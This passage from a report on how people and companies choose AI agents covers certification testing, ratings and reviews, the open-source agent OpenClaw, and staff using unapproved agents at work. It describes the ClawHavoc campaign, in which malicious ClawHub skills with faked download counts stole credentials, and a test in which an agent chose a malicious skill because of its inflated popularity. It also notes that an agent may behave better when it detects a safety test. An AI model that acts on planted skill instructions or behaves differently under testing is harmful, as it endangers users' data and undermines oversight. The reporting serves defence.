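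Tuan and Sanyal produce the tests by giving a language model a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. They compared this method with three others in finance, insurance and health care, across the United States and Vietnam, checking 1,800 generated test scenarios against 125 legal requirements. Their method covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% when the model invented tests from a set of imagined users. This advantage also appeared with two other models. However, their method did not do significantly better than a plain request (about 41%) or a request with extracts from the same industry material (about 45%).

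The best method covered about half of the requirements, short of the 95% needed for a certificate. The researchers also planted 25 faults in the agents. In the main experiment, tests from their method caught 40% of these faults when run, the lowest rate of the four methods, though the researchers found no significant difference in fault detection between methods. No agent in the study reached the 95% pass rate required for approval.

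The measurements also warrant caution. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the tests in the main experiment and judged them throughout. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, and one author designed both the industry description and the checklist of requirements. Tuan and Sanyal disclose all of this and call for outside experts and other models to repeat the judging. Parts of the system, including the gate that would block an unapproved agent, are still proposed designs.

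The pass rate is a problem even if the tests improve. Tuan and Sanyal define safety rules as ones that must hold every time the agent runs, yet the verdict depends on an average across all tests. An agent that passed 96 of 100 tests would get approval even if one of its four failures was deleting the customer database. A buyer could fix this by treating some failures as disqualifying, whatever the overall score.

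Testing a specific version can still find faults that a company-wide audit would miss. At a Vietnamese bank, the researchers ran an agent for screening new customers alongside the bank's normal process. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting removed the accent marks from Vietnamese names. The simulation tests exposed the faulty setting. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the vendor, would have been liable for the missed matches.

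## How do individuals choose agents, and what can reviews tell them?

Individuals often choose an agent that is already on their device or one they know by name. They rarely see an audit report and cannot negotiate the contract. They can learn from reviews about faults that every user runs into, such as a broken sign-in page, but very little about a harmful action that happens once in 10,000 tasks. Sellers and criminals can also fake some of the numbers that make a product look popular.

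### What a consumer has to go on

| Signal | What it reflects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Default on a device | A choice by the device's maker | Whether another agent is safer |
| Familiar brand | Advertising, and experience of the company's other products | How this agent behaves with access to accounts |
| Friend or online creator | One person's experience, and sometimes a payment | Failures too rare for that person to have met |
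| App-store rating | The satisfaction of users who left a rating | Harm that users did not notice |
| Download count | Installations, including automated ones | Whether people kept using the product |
| GitHub stars | Interest in an open-source project | Whether anyone read or ran the code |
| Public leaderboard | Scores on set tasks, or users' votes | The tools and permissions a buyer will add |
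| Free trial | Speed, ease of use and common mistakes | Rare failures, and what happens to the data |

(GitHub is a website where developers publish code, and a star there is something between a bookmark and a like.)

People can end up using a default product without choosing it. The research firm Gartner (2026) reports that 72% of consumers said generative AI appeared in their internet and app use "whether I asked for it or not". *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of agents that could act for people on matters such as energy tariffs, reports that most of the participants interviewed mainly used ChatGPT. A few used Copilot at work and Gemini on their smartphones, where Microsoft and Google can present their own products to users.

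The evidence on brands covers AI assistants in general, not only agents. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of tasks.

Many people trust a well-known assistant without having used it. Among those who had heard of ChatGPT but did not use it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. The equivalent figures were 60% for Gemini and 41% for Anthropic's Claude, though 76% of Claude's own users ranked it in their top three. Zou concludes that smaller brands have to earn trust through use, but notes that people who already trusted a brand may have been more likely to try it. Users' higher trust may also reflect good answers more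 than good privacy, which they cannot see. People also choose brands for reasons other than quality, as when some users switched apps over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

When Zou asked respondents to choose between hypothetical plans, price was the main reason for 38% of their choices. More than 80% said they were concerned about how providers used their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant was trained on them.

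A free trial gives better information about everyday use than any of these signals. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people attempt typical tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed but ran into significant problems, for instance when the agents could not do what they expected. A person could discover such a mismatch in an afternoon, but a short trial, like a company's pilot, is unlikely to reveal rare failures.

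### What Comet's users handed over

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) is the first large field study of a general-purpose consumer agent. Perplexity, which sells the agent, conducted the study with a Harvard researcher. The agent is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can click, type and log in on the user's behalf. The researchers had records of millions of users and hundreds of millions of requests between July and October 2025. To find out what people used the agent for, they took a random sample of 100,000 agent users and sorted all of their requests to the agent with an automated classifier.

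Personal matters made up 55% of these requests, work 30% and education 16%. Users in digital technology were the largest occupational group, at 28% of those who tried the agent. People with access from launch day made nine times as many requests on average as those who got access in October. But they also had about five times as long to make them, and many were paying $200 a month for Perplexity's most expensive plan, so the ninefold difference exaggerates how much keener they were.

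People mostly asked the agent to find things rather than buy them. Of the requests about shopping for goods, 72% involved searching for products, 20% involved adding something to a cart, and no more than 5% involved a purchase. Of the requests about flights, 93% involved a search and under 10% a booking. People who shop without an agent also search far more often than they buy, so this pattern may not reflect caution about money.

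Users were more willing to let agents act in their accounts. Of the requests about email, 31% involved deleting messages or unsubscribing from mailing lists, and 31% of those about managing accounts involved registering or logging in. Deleting the wrong message can do more harm than buying the wrong product, which the user can usually return.

The study excluded business accounts, private-browsing sessions and anyone who had refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training, so it leaves out some of the most careful users. It recorded what people did with Comet, but not why they picked it over another agent.

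A newer study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), examines Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, and compares individual users, users in organisations and OpenAI's own staff. It describes individuals' use as varied and often poorly integrated into their routines. Both studies concern American products. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) finds the same limitation across this research, with little evidence from Chinese platforms.

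### Why surveys disagree about delegation

*Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries about three levels of delegation. Of those surveyed, 74% would tell an agent to carry out a specific task, such as returning a pair of shoes. A smaller share, 32%, would let it make the final choice of what to buy within limits such as a budget, but would check that choice before approving payment. Only 9% would let it choose and pay on its own.

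Gartner's figure looks much lower. In its January survey of 322 American consumers, at most 11% were willing to let AI make purchase decisions, even for cheap goods such as household supplies. More of them, 31%, were willing to let AI narrow down their choices of household supplies.

The two surveys' results are closer than they seem. The 32% in Accenture's survey kept the right to refuse the payment. If Gartner's respondents took "make purchase decisions" to mean buying without approval, the matching Accenture figure is 9%. The remaining gap of two percentage points is within the margin of error for Gartner's sample, about three points either way.

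Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent completing and paying for a purchase by itself, even if they could set spending limits. The remaining quarter is larger than Accenture's 9%, but it may include people with no strong feeling, and those who are comfortable with the idea may not have decided to try it.

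More people say yes when asked whether they would "trust" an agent. Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* reports a Harris Poll of 2,180 American adults in which 39% trusted AI agents to make everyday purchases for them. Accenture's headline figure is that 74% would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase. Someone could agree with that and still want to approve every payment, or might just have little trust in their friend's taste. Accenture sells companies advice on preparing for AI shopping, so its 9% figure deserves more weight than its 74%.

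The type of purchase also makes some difference. In Accenture's survey, the share of respondents open to fully autonomous buying ranged from 7% for travel to 12.5% for recurring services, such as insurance and utilities. McKinsey's *AI to browse but not to buy* found that 47% of European consumers were uncomfortable with AI automatically managing even recurring purchases.

All the interviewees in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as they came to trust it. In Accenture's survey, 31% of respondents said that trying low-cost, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents. However, a few successes are weak evidence that an agent is safe.

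### One bad review among 400

Ratings combine many people's experiences, so they should reveal failures that one person would miss. How well they do this depends on how many users notice a failure and write about it.

Suppose a shopping agent has 20,000 users who each give it 50 tasks, a million tasks in all. Once in 10,000 tasks on average it does something harmful, such as sending card details to a fake shop. That makes 100 harmful failures. Users notice 20% of them, and 5% of those who notice write a review. The result is one review. (These figures are illustrative.)

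If the agent has 400 reviews with an average of 4.6 stars, and one of them becomes a one-star review about the fake shop, the new average is

4.6 − (4.6 − 1) ÷ 400 = 4.591.

An app store that shows ratings to one decimal place would still display 4.6. One such review is also only the average, and more than a third of the time the agent would have none by chance.

This can happen even if every review is honest, because about 99.5% of the users never encountered the failure, and their five-star reviews describe what they saw.

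An agent ten times as dangerous, doing harm once in 1,000 tasks, would receive ten such reviews, and its average would be 4.51, only a tenth of a star lower. The ratings of two equally safe agents could easily differ by that much because one had a more attractive design.

Now suppose that an update breaks the sign-in page. All 20,000 users notice, and 5% of them write one-star reviews, the same share as before. The 1,000 new reviews lower the average of all 1,400 to about 2.0, which gives the vendor a strong reason to fix the page the same day.

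Privacy failures are at the other extreme. If users noticed only one leak in 100, it would take 2,000 leaks to produce one review. Someone who reads the reviews is more likely to learn of a leak than someone who relies on the average rating, especially if they sort by lowest score, but they still have to find that one complaint among others about prices and passwords.

Even for ordinary products, customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality, according to research by Bart de Langhe and colleagues cited in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025).

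### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw, originally called ClawdBot, is a free, open-source agent developed by Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own machine and can read messages, send emails and book restaurants. In early 2026 it spread among individuals largely through publicity and word of mouth.

OpenClaw gained more than 179,000 GitHub stars within weeks, reached the top of the programmers' forum Hacker News and attracted coverage from the *Financial Times* and *The New York Times*, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Moltbook, a linked social network for AI agents, added to the attention when it opened on 28 January and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May OpenClaw had over 360,000 stars and was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub,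 and attributes its rapid adoption to convenience and low setup cost.

GitHub stars measure interest rather than use. *Governance by Design* (2026) estimates more than two million monthly users, based on GitHub traffic and download figures. Automated downloads may inflate this figure, and nobody has sales records to check it against.

Two security experts gave early warnings about OpenClaw in February interviews for *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026). Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University suggested that the average user might want to stay away, because most people were unlikely to understand the security problems fully. Ben Seri of Zafran Security doubted that people's curiosity could be suppressed and advised them to experiment as if handling explosives in a chemistry lab. He explained OpenClaw's appeal by saying, "The only rule is that it has no rules." Some employers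 banned OpenClaw, but its number of stars roughly doubled in the three months after the first wave of publicity.

Shea-Blymyer pointed out that the more access people give such an agent, the more interesting and dangerous it becomes. Users see the benefits every day but may never see the danger, so enthusiastic recommendations are likely even if the agent is unsafe.

### Malicious add-ons with good numbers

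Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are add-ons that consist mainly of written instructions for the agent, such as how to manage a calendar. They can find skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace. A skill can use whatever access the agent has, so a malicious one can do a lot of damage.

In late January 2026, the security firm Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, and on 1 February it disclosed an attack campaign known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, then inflated download counts and ratings so that the malicious versions ranked above the real ones. The skills stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to access AI models. The attackers needed only an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub.

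Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%), and that the security company Bitdefender later found at least 824 among more than 10,700 (about 8%). Later reporting put the total at 1,184. A separate audit, *ClawdPwned*, classified 49 of 2,556 skills (2%) as likely malicious. The audits looked at different sets of skills and may have defined "malicious" differently.

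A user who picked ten skills at random would have an 18% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at the lowest rate and a 72% chance at the highest. In practice, users look for popular skills rather than picking at random, which is why it was worth faking the counts.

Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a test in which the security company's researchers published a skill that appeared to manage Outlook email and calendars but also sent them each user's name and network domain. A flaw in ClawHub let them inflate the skill's download count without limit. After they requested more than 20,000 downloads, the skill rose to first place in its category. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's team fixed it within 24 hours.

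Silverfort's experiment showed that the count was easy to fake and that people installed a skill whose apparent popularity was almost entirely invented. It could not show how many people the fake count persuaded, because Silverfort had no identical skill with an honest count for comparison. The skill's 3,900 runs could also have come from far fewer users.

The same trick can fool agents. When Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendars, the agent picked the malicious one and cited its high score, which depended partly on downloads. In shopping experiments, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* found that a higher rating made 14 of 17 AI models between 30 and 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with about five points for people. Fake ratings may therefore become more profitable as consumers let agents shop for them.

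ClawHub responded to the February reports by adding automated scanners. These helped, but between February and May Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two stole data from Apple computers, and another avoided detection because its file was too large for the scanners to check. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

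### Who reviewed the other 65,000?

The ClawHub marketplace grew much faster than anyone could review it, which left most skills without reviews. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 skills in March and 65,175 in June. The most popular tenth received 47% of all downloads, while 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment.

Xiong and Zhang also searched the skills' text for signs of sensitive powers, such as running commands or using passwords, and found them in 85% of the skills they could read. The search was so broad that even a web address could count, so a match does not mean that a skill is dangerous. But the result does suggest that reviewing most of the skills would have served some purpose.

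Download counts were not a reliable guide to choosing skills. The researchers checked which skills were still on the marketplace three weeks later, as a rough test of whether the counts had any lasting value. The relationship between downloads and survival reversed when they looked only at skills from before late March, so choosing the skill with more downloads could have worked for one group of skills and failed for another.

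The three scanners also disagreed on 23,702, or 38%, of the 61,990 skills they had all assessed. To find out which was right, two annotators examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and judged that 69 needed further human review. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the scanners had caught between 22% and 61% of such skills, depending on the scanner. The annotators also flagged skills that were merely careless with privacy or money, so these are not malware detection rates. The sample came from only 276 skills with complete records, so the rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

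### The trade in stars and reviews

People were selling fake popularity before OpenClaw existed. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. They also looked for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same 30 days, as hired accounts would if a seller had promised quick delivery.

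Researchers found about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub. Popular projects sometimes receive fake stars they never asked for, because hired accounts star them to look normal. The researchers therefore counted a project as having run a fake-star campaign only if fake stars made up more than half of its new stars in some month and more than a tenth of its total. GitHub no longer hosted 90% of the 18,617 projects that met this test, compared with 5% of a random sample, which supports the suspicion that most were fraudulent.

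Many of the deleted projects were named as if they offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most contained malware. Among the surviving projects they examined, AI was the largest category after spam and phishing. Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but in July 2024 about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had run a fake-star campaign. The data end before OpenClaw's rise, so they cannot show whether anyone bought stars for it.

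Bought stars did little for projects that wanted lasting users, because they attracted extra attention for less than two months and then became a liability. This is somewhat reassuring for users choosing a long-established project, but even a brief boost can help a thief, who needs only a few minutes on a victim's computer.

Sellers of other products fake reviews too. In 2014 Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared hotel reviews on Expedia, which accepted them only from customers who had booked through the site, with those on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post. Hotels whose neighbours had the most to gain from faking reviews had relatively more negative reviews on TripAdvisor. This is hard to explain unless some of the neighbours were writing fake reviews.

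### The case for relying on reputation

Consumers would still be worse off without ratings. Ratings are free to read and can drop within hours of a bad update, whereas a vendor's audit may be a year old. The 20,000 users in the example ran a million tasks in total, far more than a company would run in a pilot.

Users also give agents real work. An agent may behave better when it detects a safety test, but it has no such reason to behave well while booking someone's train ticket. A large body of honest reviews therefore contains evidence about how agents behave outside tests, which is hard to produce in a laboratory.

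Vendors also lose business when reviews reveal faults. Consumers can leave at the end of the month, and a vendor whose rating falls to 2.0 loses new customers at once. For an agent that only searches and summarises, visible faults may be most of what matters. The argument for relying on reputation is weakest for an agent with access to money, passwords or a mailbox, because its worst failures are rare or hard to see.

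### Which improvements have evidence behind them?

The hotel study gives fairly good support for limiting reviews to verified customers, because this makes each fake review more expensive. This rule is harder to apply to open-source software, which people can download without an account or a purchase.

Marketplaces can also make their rankings harder to manipulate. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns reached GitHub's list of trending projects. He and colleagues take this as a sign that GitHub's ranking method filters out most superficial popularity, though the archive they used covered only five programming languages. ClawHub closed one way of cheating when it repaired its download counter, and its scanners stop some malicious skills, but a clean scan does not prove that a skill is safe.

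The evidence on safety labels is mixed. In Zou's experiment with hypothetical plans, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it promised that no human would review their conversations, and they valued that promise at $11.20 a month. People seem to respond when a label tells them about a quality they could not otherwise see. But they valued a promise not to train on their conversations at only $2.97, so a label does not guarantee the vendor much reward. Hypothetical choices may also overstate what people would pay.

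Studies of restaurants are a reason for caution about whether public ratings improve safety. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues, using more data, found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. They traced the apparent fall largely to an earlier salmonella outbreak. Agents are also harder to inspect than kitchens and can change overnight.

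The case for a public register of incidents is based more on arithmetic than on studies of agents. In the earlier example, users noticed 20 harmful failures, but only one reached the reviews. If all 20 had reached a register that also recorded the million tasks, a reader would have estimated one failure in 50,000 tasks. The true rate was five times as high, because users missed another 80 failures. But the more dangerous agent would have had about 200 reports for the same number of tasks, and readers could see that difference much more easily than the difference between 4.6 and 4.5 stars.

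The register would need the number of tasks each agent has performed, because otherwise the most popular agent would look like the most dangerous one. Usually only the vendor knows that number. The register would also need a way to check reports against the agent's logs, since a rival could file false incident reports as easily as false reviews.

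## What happens when employees bring their own agents to work?

An employee who connects a private agent to a work account gives it much of their own access without any review by the company's security staff or lawyers. In one 2026 survey, about half of office workers who use AI admitted to using an AI tool without approval. Companies later sign contracts for some of the tools that employees first signed up for privately.

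### Connecting a private agent to a work mailbox

Suppose a buyer at the retailer wants help with emails from suppliers. She signs up for an agent with her personal email address, pays with her own card and accepts the vendor's consumer terms. When the agent offers to connect to her mailbox, she logs in to her work account and approves the permissions it requests. The email system then issues a token, a digital key that lets the agent read her messages, and perhaps send them, without her password. The token works until it expires or someone cancels it.

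An employee can connect her own agent to her work email in a few minutes. The agent can then read anything colleagues have sent her, including supplier prices and complaints about staff. An administrator can set the email system to require the IT department's consent before outside software connects, but if nobody has done so, she can approve the connection herself.

Popular agents are easy to connect to work accounts. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that Codex can connect to email, calendars, documents and messaging apps such as Slack and Teams, and that one click sets up a daily briefing on meetings and unread messages. After that, the agent reads the employee's mail every morning without being asked.

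OpenClaw can get in another way because it runs on the user's own computer. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists what OpenClaw needs access to in order to work as designed, including passwords, browser cookies and all the files on the machine. Some cookies keep a browser logged in to websites. An agent that can use them may reach the buyer's work email without asking for a token, so the administrator's consent setting would not stop it.

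### What the company loses

When a retailer's buyer uses a personal agent at work, the buyer has a contract with the vendor, but the retailer does not. The retailer therefore cannot demand zero data retention, audit the vendor or claim for a breach, and the vendor handles the retailer's data under its weaker consumer terms. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) adds that a company may not be able to find out where its data is or enforce its own rules on deleting it.

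The retailer also loses most of the record of what the agent did. Its email system may log that outside software opened 4,000 messages, but the buyer's instructions and the agent's replies are in her private account. If the agent emails a supplier to accept a higher price, the message comes from her address, and the retailer may not know that an agent wrote it.

Companies have trouble controlling access tokens even for agents they approved. In Barry's *Enterprises Are Handing Over Authority and Calling It a Software Purchase*, Chris Camacho of the security company Abstract says that when most organisations end a contract with a vendor, they think they have cancelled all of its tokens but haven't checked. A company that doesn't know an employee is using an agent can't list the tokens it would need to cancel.

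If an employee who bought her own agent resigns, closing her work account should cut the agent off from her mailbox. But closing the account does not cancel a key to another system that she pasted into the agent's settings, or delete the emails the vendor has already copied. She can also take the agent and its saved notes to her next employer.

### How employers and governments reacted to OpenClaw

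In February 2026 the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told employees that they were restricting OpenClaw. Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices, according to Financial News (2026), which describes the three companies' restrictions as the first formal bans on a specific AI tool by Korean companies since those on the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier. Meta also banned OpenClaw over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor.

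China's restrictions followed in March. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. According to the fullest account, The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), some notices banned certain employees from installing it on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required only prior approval. Several organisations told employees to report existing installations so that security staff could check and possibly remove them. Parashuraman (2026), in a Reuters item with the same headline, noted that Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report.

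The vulnerability database of China's industry ministry published security guidelines, and the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. While the Chinese state was keeping OpenClaw off its own computers, cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies to start-ups that built on it, and Tencent and Alibaba were releasing versions that people could install with one click.

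The Korean companies made a similar distinction. Kakao's developer platform, PlayMCP, now supports OpenClaw, according to Digital Today, so outside developers can connect the agent to Kakao's calendar and maps. Naver has given its entire engineering organisation Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic. Naver therefore accepts agents on its engineers' computers when it has chosen the vendor.

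Samsung Electronics took longer to make this change. It banned ChatGPT and similar tools in 2023 after an engineer reportedly uploaded sensitive information, and warned staff that they could lose their jobs, but later called the ban temporary, according to Fortune (2023). Samsung SDS, a sister company, is now expanding Claude use among Samsung Electronics employees, Edaily reports.

Agents from large vendors have become common at work. In *Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026), the security company Netskope reports that 75% of the organisations it monitors use Claude Code and 58% use Codex, both up from negligible levels a year earlier. These figures cover both approved and unapproved use.

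### How common is unapproved use?

For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, the most detailed recent survey, a research firm questioned 492 office workers and 292 executives in seven countries in March 2026. Of the workers, 52% said they had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from their IT or security team, and 24% said they did so regularly. Meanwhile, 90% of the executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used.

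The 52% is a share of workers who had used AI in the previous three months, not of all employees. The question covered any AI tool, so the figure includes people who once asked a chatbot to shorten a memo as well as people who gave an agent access to a mailbox. The share varied by country, from 67% in the United States to 32% in Germany and 31% in France. If the workers were spread across countries like the whole sample, France and Germany each had only about 50, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for each country. Even so, chance would not easily explain the gap with the United States.

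Okta, which sells software that controls access to company systems, also found that more than 20% of workers who used unapproved tools had shared login details with AI. The survey question covered any AI tool used in the past six months, so some of those details may have gone into approved tools.

Figures on agents alone are less reliable. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work, but this comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders, not employees. These leaders may know what their monitoring tools detect, but they can only guess how much use the tools miss.

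Barry cites a survey by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing agents, in which 14% of agents went live with full security and IT approval. He gives neither the sample nor the wording of the question. If the 14% is a share of companies, most agents could still have been approved. For example, if ten companies had ten agents each, and one approved all of its agents while the others approved all but one, 91% of agents would have full approval but only 10% of companies would have fully approved all of theirs. Even if the 14% is a share of agents, the other 86% may not all be agents that employees brought in privately, because some may have passed part of the approval process or come from the company's own engineers.

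Gravitee (2026) also reports, on a clearer basis, that companies do not actively monitor or secure 47% of their agents. The December 2025 survey covered 750 technology managers, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, at firms with at least 250 employees (Gravitee, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, 2026). This figure too is a poor measure of unapproved use, because a company can approve an agent and then fail to monitor it.

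Usage records don't depend on what employees are willing to admit. Akamai's figures, which come from LayerX, a security company it bought, show that 47% of AI conversations at work ran through personal identities. Of the remaining 53%, 14.4% used a work email address with a personal subscription. In total, about 55% of conversations took place outside a company licence. Personal accounts were behind more than 60% of ChatGPT conversations but under 10% of those with the business version of Microsoft's Copilot.

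Netskope tracks people rather than conversations. The table combines data from its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* with data from its July update, as described by Lagonsin (2026) in *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*. Shares that Netskope did not publish are calculated by subtraction.

| AI users at Netskope's customers | Personal accounts only | Both | Company accounts only |
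|---|---|---|---|
| About late 2024 | 74% | 4% | 21% |
| About late 2025 | 38% | 9% | 53% |
| July 2026 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

The share of generative AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in the year to late 2025, but their number probably grew, because the average organisation's total number of users tripled. A company that started with 100 users, 78 of them with personal accounts, would have had 300 a year later, 141 of them with personal accounts. These figures come from Netskope's customers, who pay for monitoring, so personal use may be higher at other companies. Some employers permit personal accounts.

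### From private sign-up to company contract

Many vendors also find business customers through private use. In their survey of US companies, Tully and colleagues estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications came through products that individual users adopted first, compared with 7% for traditional software. That is about $5 billion of the $19 billion they estimated for the whole market in 2025. Adding tools that employees pay for with personal cards brings the share close to 40%, though this depends on a rough estimate of how much of that use is for work.

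The coding tool Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies. n8n, which makes open-source automation software, signed formal contracts with companies only after hundreds of their employees were already using the product. Okta's *Enterprise AI Index* describes the same sequence for chatbots, where employees used personal accounts until business versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini brought that use into official processes.

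Vendors design for employees who bring their own agents by making it cheap for one person to start. OpenAI includes Codex in ChatGPT plans at little or no extra cost, and Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), from another security vendor, credits this pricing for Codex's rapid growth in users. The features a company needs, such as central logs and a way to remove users, are often in a more expensive business plan. A vendor may also know more about a company's unapproved use than the company does, because it can count how many people have signed up with the company's email addresses. It can then show the total to the company's IT department.

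If 300 employees have used an agent for three months, their manager can learn which tasks it does well and whether people keep using it, which are hard to judge from a sales demonstration. At 20 tasks a week each, they have given it about 78,000 tasks, far more than most pilots would. But the company has no logs of those tasks, so it can't use them to estimate how often the agent did something harmful.

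The safety review also starts late, when refusing the agent means taking it away from 300 people who have built their work around it. The vendor knows this when it negotiates the contract. The company can at least cancel the old tokens, require employees to move to business accounts and ask the vendor to delete what the private accounts collected, but none of this happens automatically when the contract is signed.

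### What can an employer do about it?

| Response | What it can prevent | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Use on computers and networks the company controls | They use a private phone or home computer |
| Approved alternative | Private sign-ups for the same tasks | They keep a private account for what the approved tool lacks |
| Fast review of low-risk tools | Long waits for tools that could do little harm | The tool gains new powers after approval |
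| Limits on access | Agents reaching work email and files | They copy or forward the material themselves |

Bans are quick, which is useful when a product has serious known faults. Netskope found that 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps. It concludes that blocking works, because the number of apps it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year while the average organisation went from using six to eight. That is weak evidence, since most of the new apps might have attracted few users even without blocking. Netskope also sells blocking tools, and it cannot see what employees do on private phones away from their employer's network.

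The evidence for approved alternatives is somewhat better. As the share of users with company accounts rose from 25% to 62%, the share with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%. In Europe, according to Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*, company accounts rose from 28% to 72% and personal ones fell from 79% to 43%. These shifts are consistent with company accounts replacing personal ones, but companies that bought licences may also have tightened their rules in the same year. The approved tools also have to be good enough. In Okta's survey, 49% of the workers who used unapproved tools said the approved ones did not meet their needs.

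The decline in personal use levelled off around March 2026 and has since begun to reverse. Lagonsin reports that this may be because some organisations are restricting personal tools without moving all their staff to approved ones. If so, restrictions alone are not enough. Microsoft recommends both offering secure alternatives and blocking unauthorised apps, though it sells products for both.

A fast review for low-risk tools can free staff to examine the dangerous requests. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company receives 60 requests for AI tools a year and spends 60 hours reviewing each. That takes 3,600 hours, about two people's work for a year. If 45 of the tools handle only public information and need three hours each, the total falls to 1,035 hours, and the other 15 requests still get a full review. The approval should specify both the product and the access it covers, because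 a tool that summarises public web pages today may add a feature that reads email next month.

Limits on access work even if the company has never heard of the agent. An email system that rejects outside connections unless the IT department has approved them would have stopped the buyer's agent at its first request. She could still have forwarded messages to a private mailbox, but she would have had to do that deliberately. For software such as OpenClaw, the company also has to control what people can install on work computers. It can still let a few employees try the agent on a spare machine with invented emails, which protects real data but makes the trial a weaker test of how useful the agent would be in their jobs.

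Training probably adds less, because only 6% of the employees in Okta's survey who used unapproved tools said they had not known they needed approval. Clearer rules might help more, since 57% of all the workers surveyed said their employer's AI policy was unclear, hard to find or non-existent.

### Does slow approval cause unapproved use?

In Okta's survey, 80% of those who used unapproved tools said it was easier to use their own accounts, and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered this normal. Fewer (57%) said approval was too slow or difficult. Respondents could give several reasons. The complaint about slow approval is understandable, since approval often takes months and a private sign-up takes minutes, but it is also a more respectable excuse than convenience.

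Even if approval took only a day, using a personal agent would still be somewhat more convenient. The buyer already has one on her phone that knows her preferences, and she can use it without waiting for permission. Netskope's figures also show more people using both personal and company accounts, so giving employees a company account does not always end their personal use.

Comparisons between companies don't show whether faster approval reduces unapproved AI use. Cyberhaven found that 42.3% of employees at companies with 100 to 1,500 staff used generative AI apps in June 2026, compared with 31.5% at larger ones, and suggests that the smaller companies' shorter purchasing cycles and lighter oversight explain the gap. If so, faster approval goes with more AI use overall, but the figures don't separate approved use from unapproved. In Okta's survey, employees at French and German companies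 reported about half as much unapproved use as those at American ones, but the survey gives no sign that French and German companies approve tools faster.

Slow approval is probably one of several reasons employees use unapproved agents, and speeding it up should reduce that use most among employees who asked for a tool and gave up waiting. A company could measure the effect by promising a randomly chosen half of its departments an answer on low-risk tools within two days, then comparing how many unapproved agents tried to connect to work accounts in each half. Counting these attempts would be more reliable than asking employees, who may not want to admit what they use.

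## What happens when customer requirements and vendor safety rules conflict?

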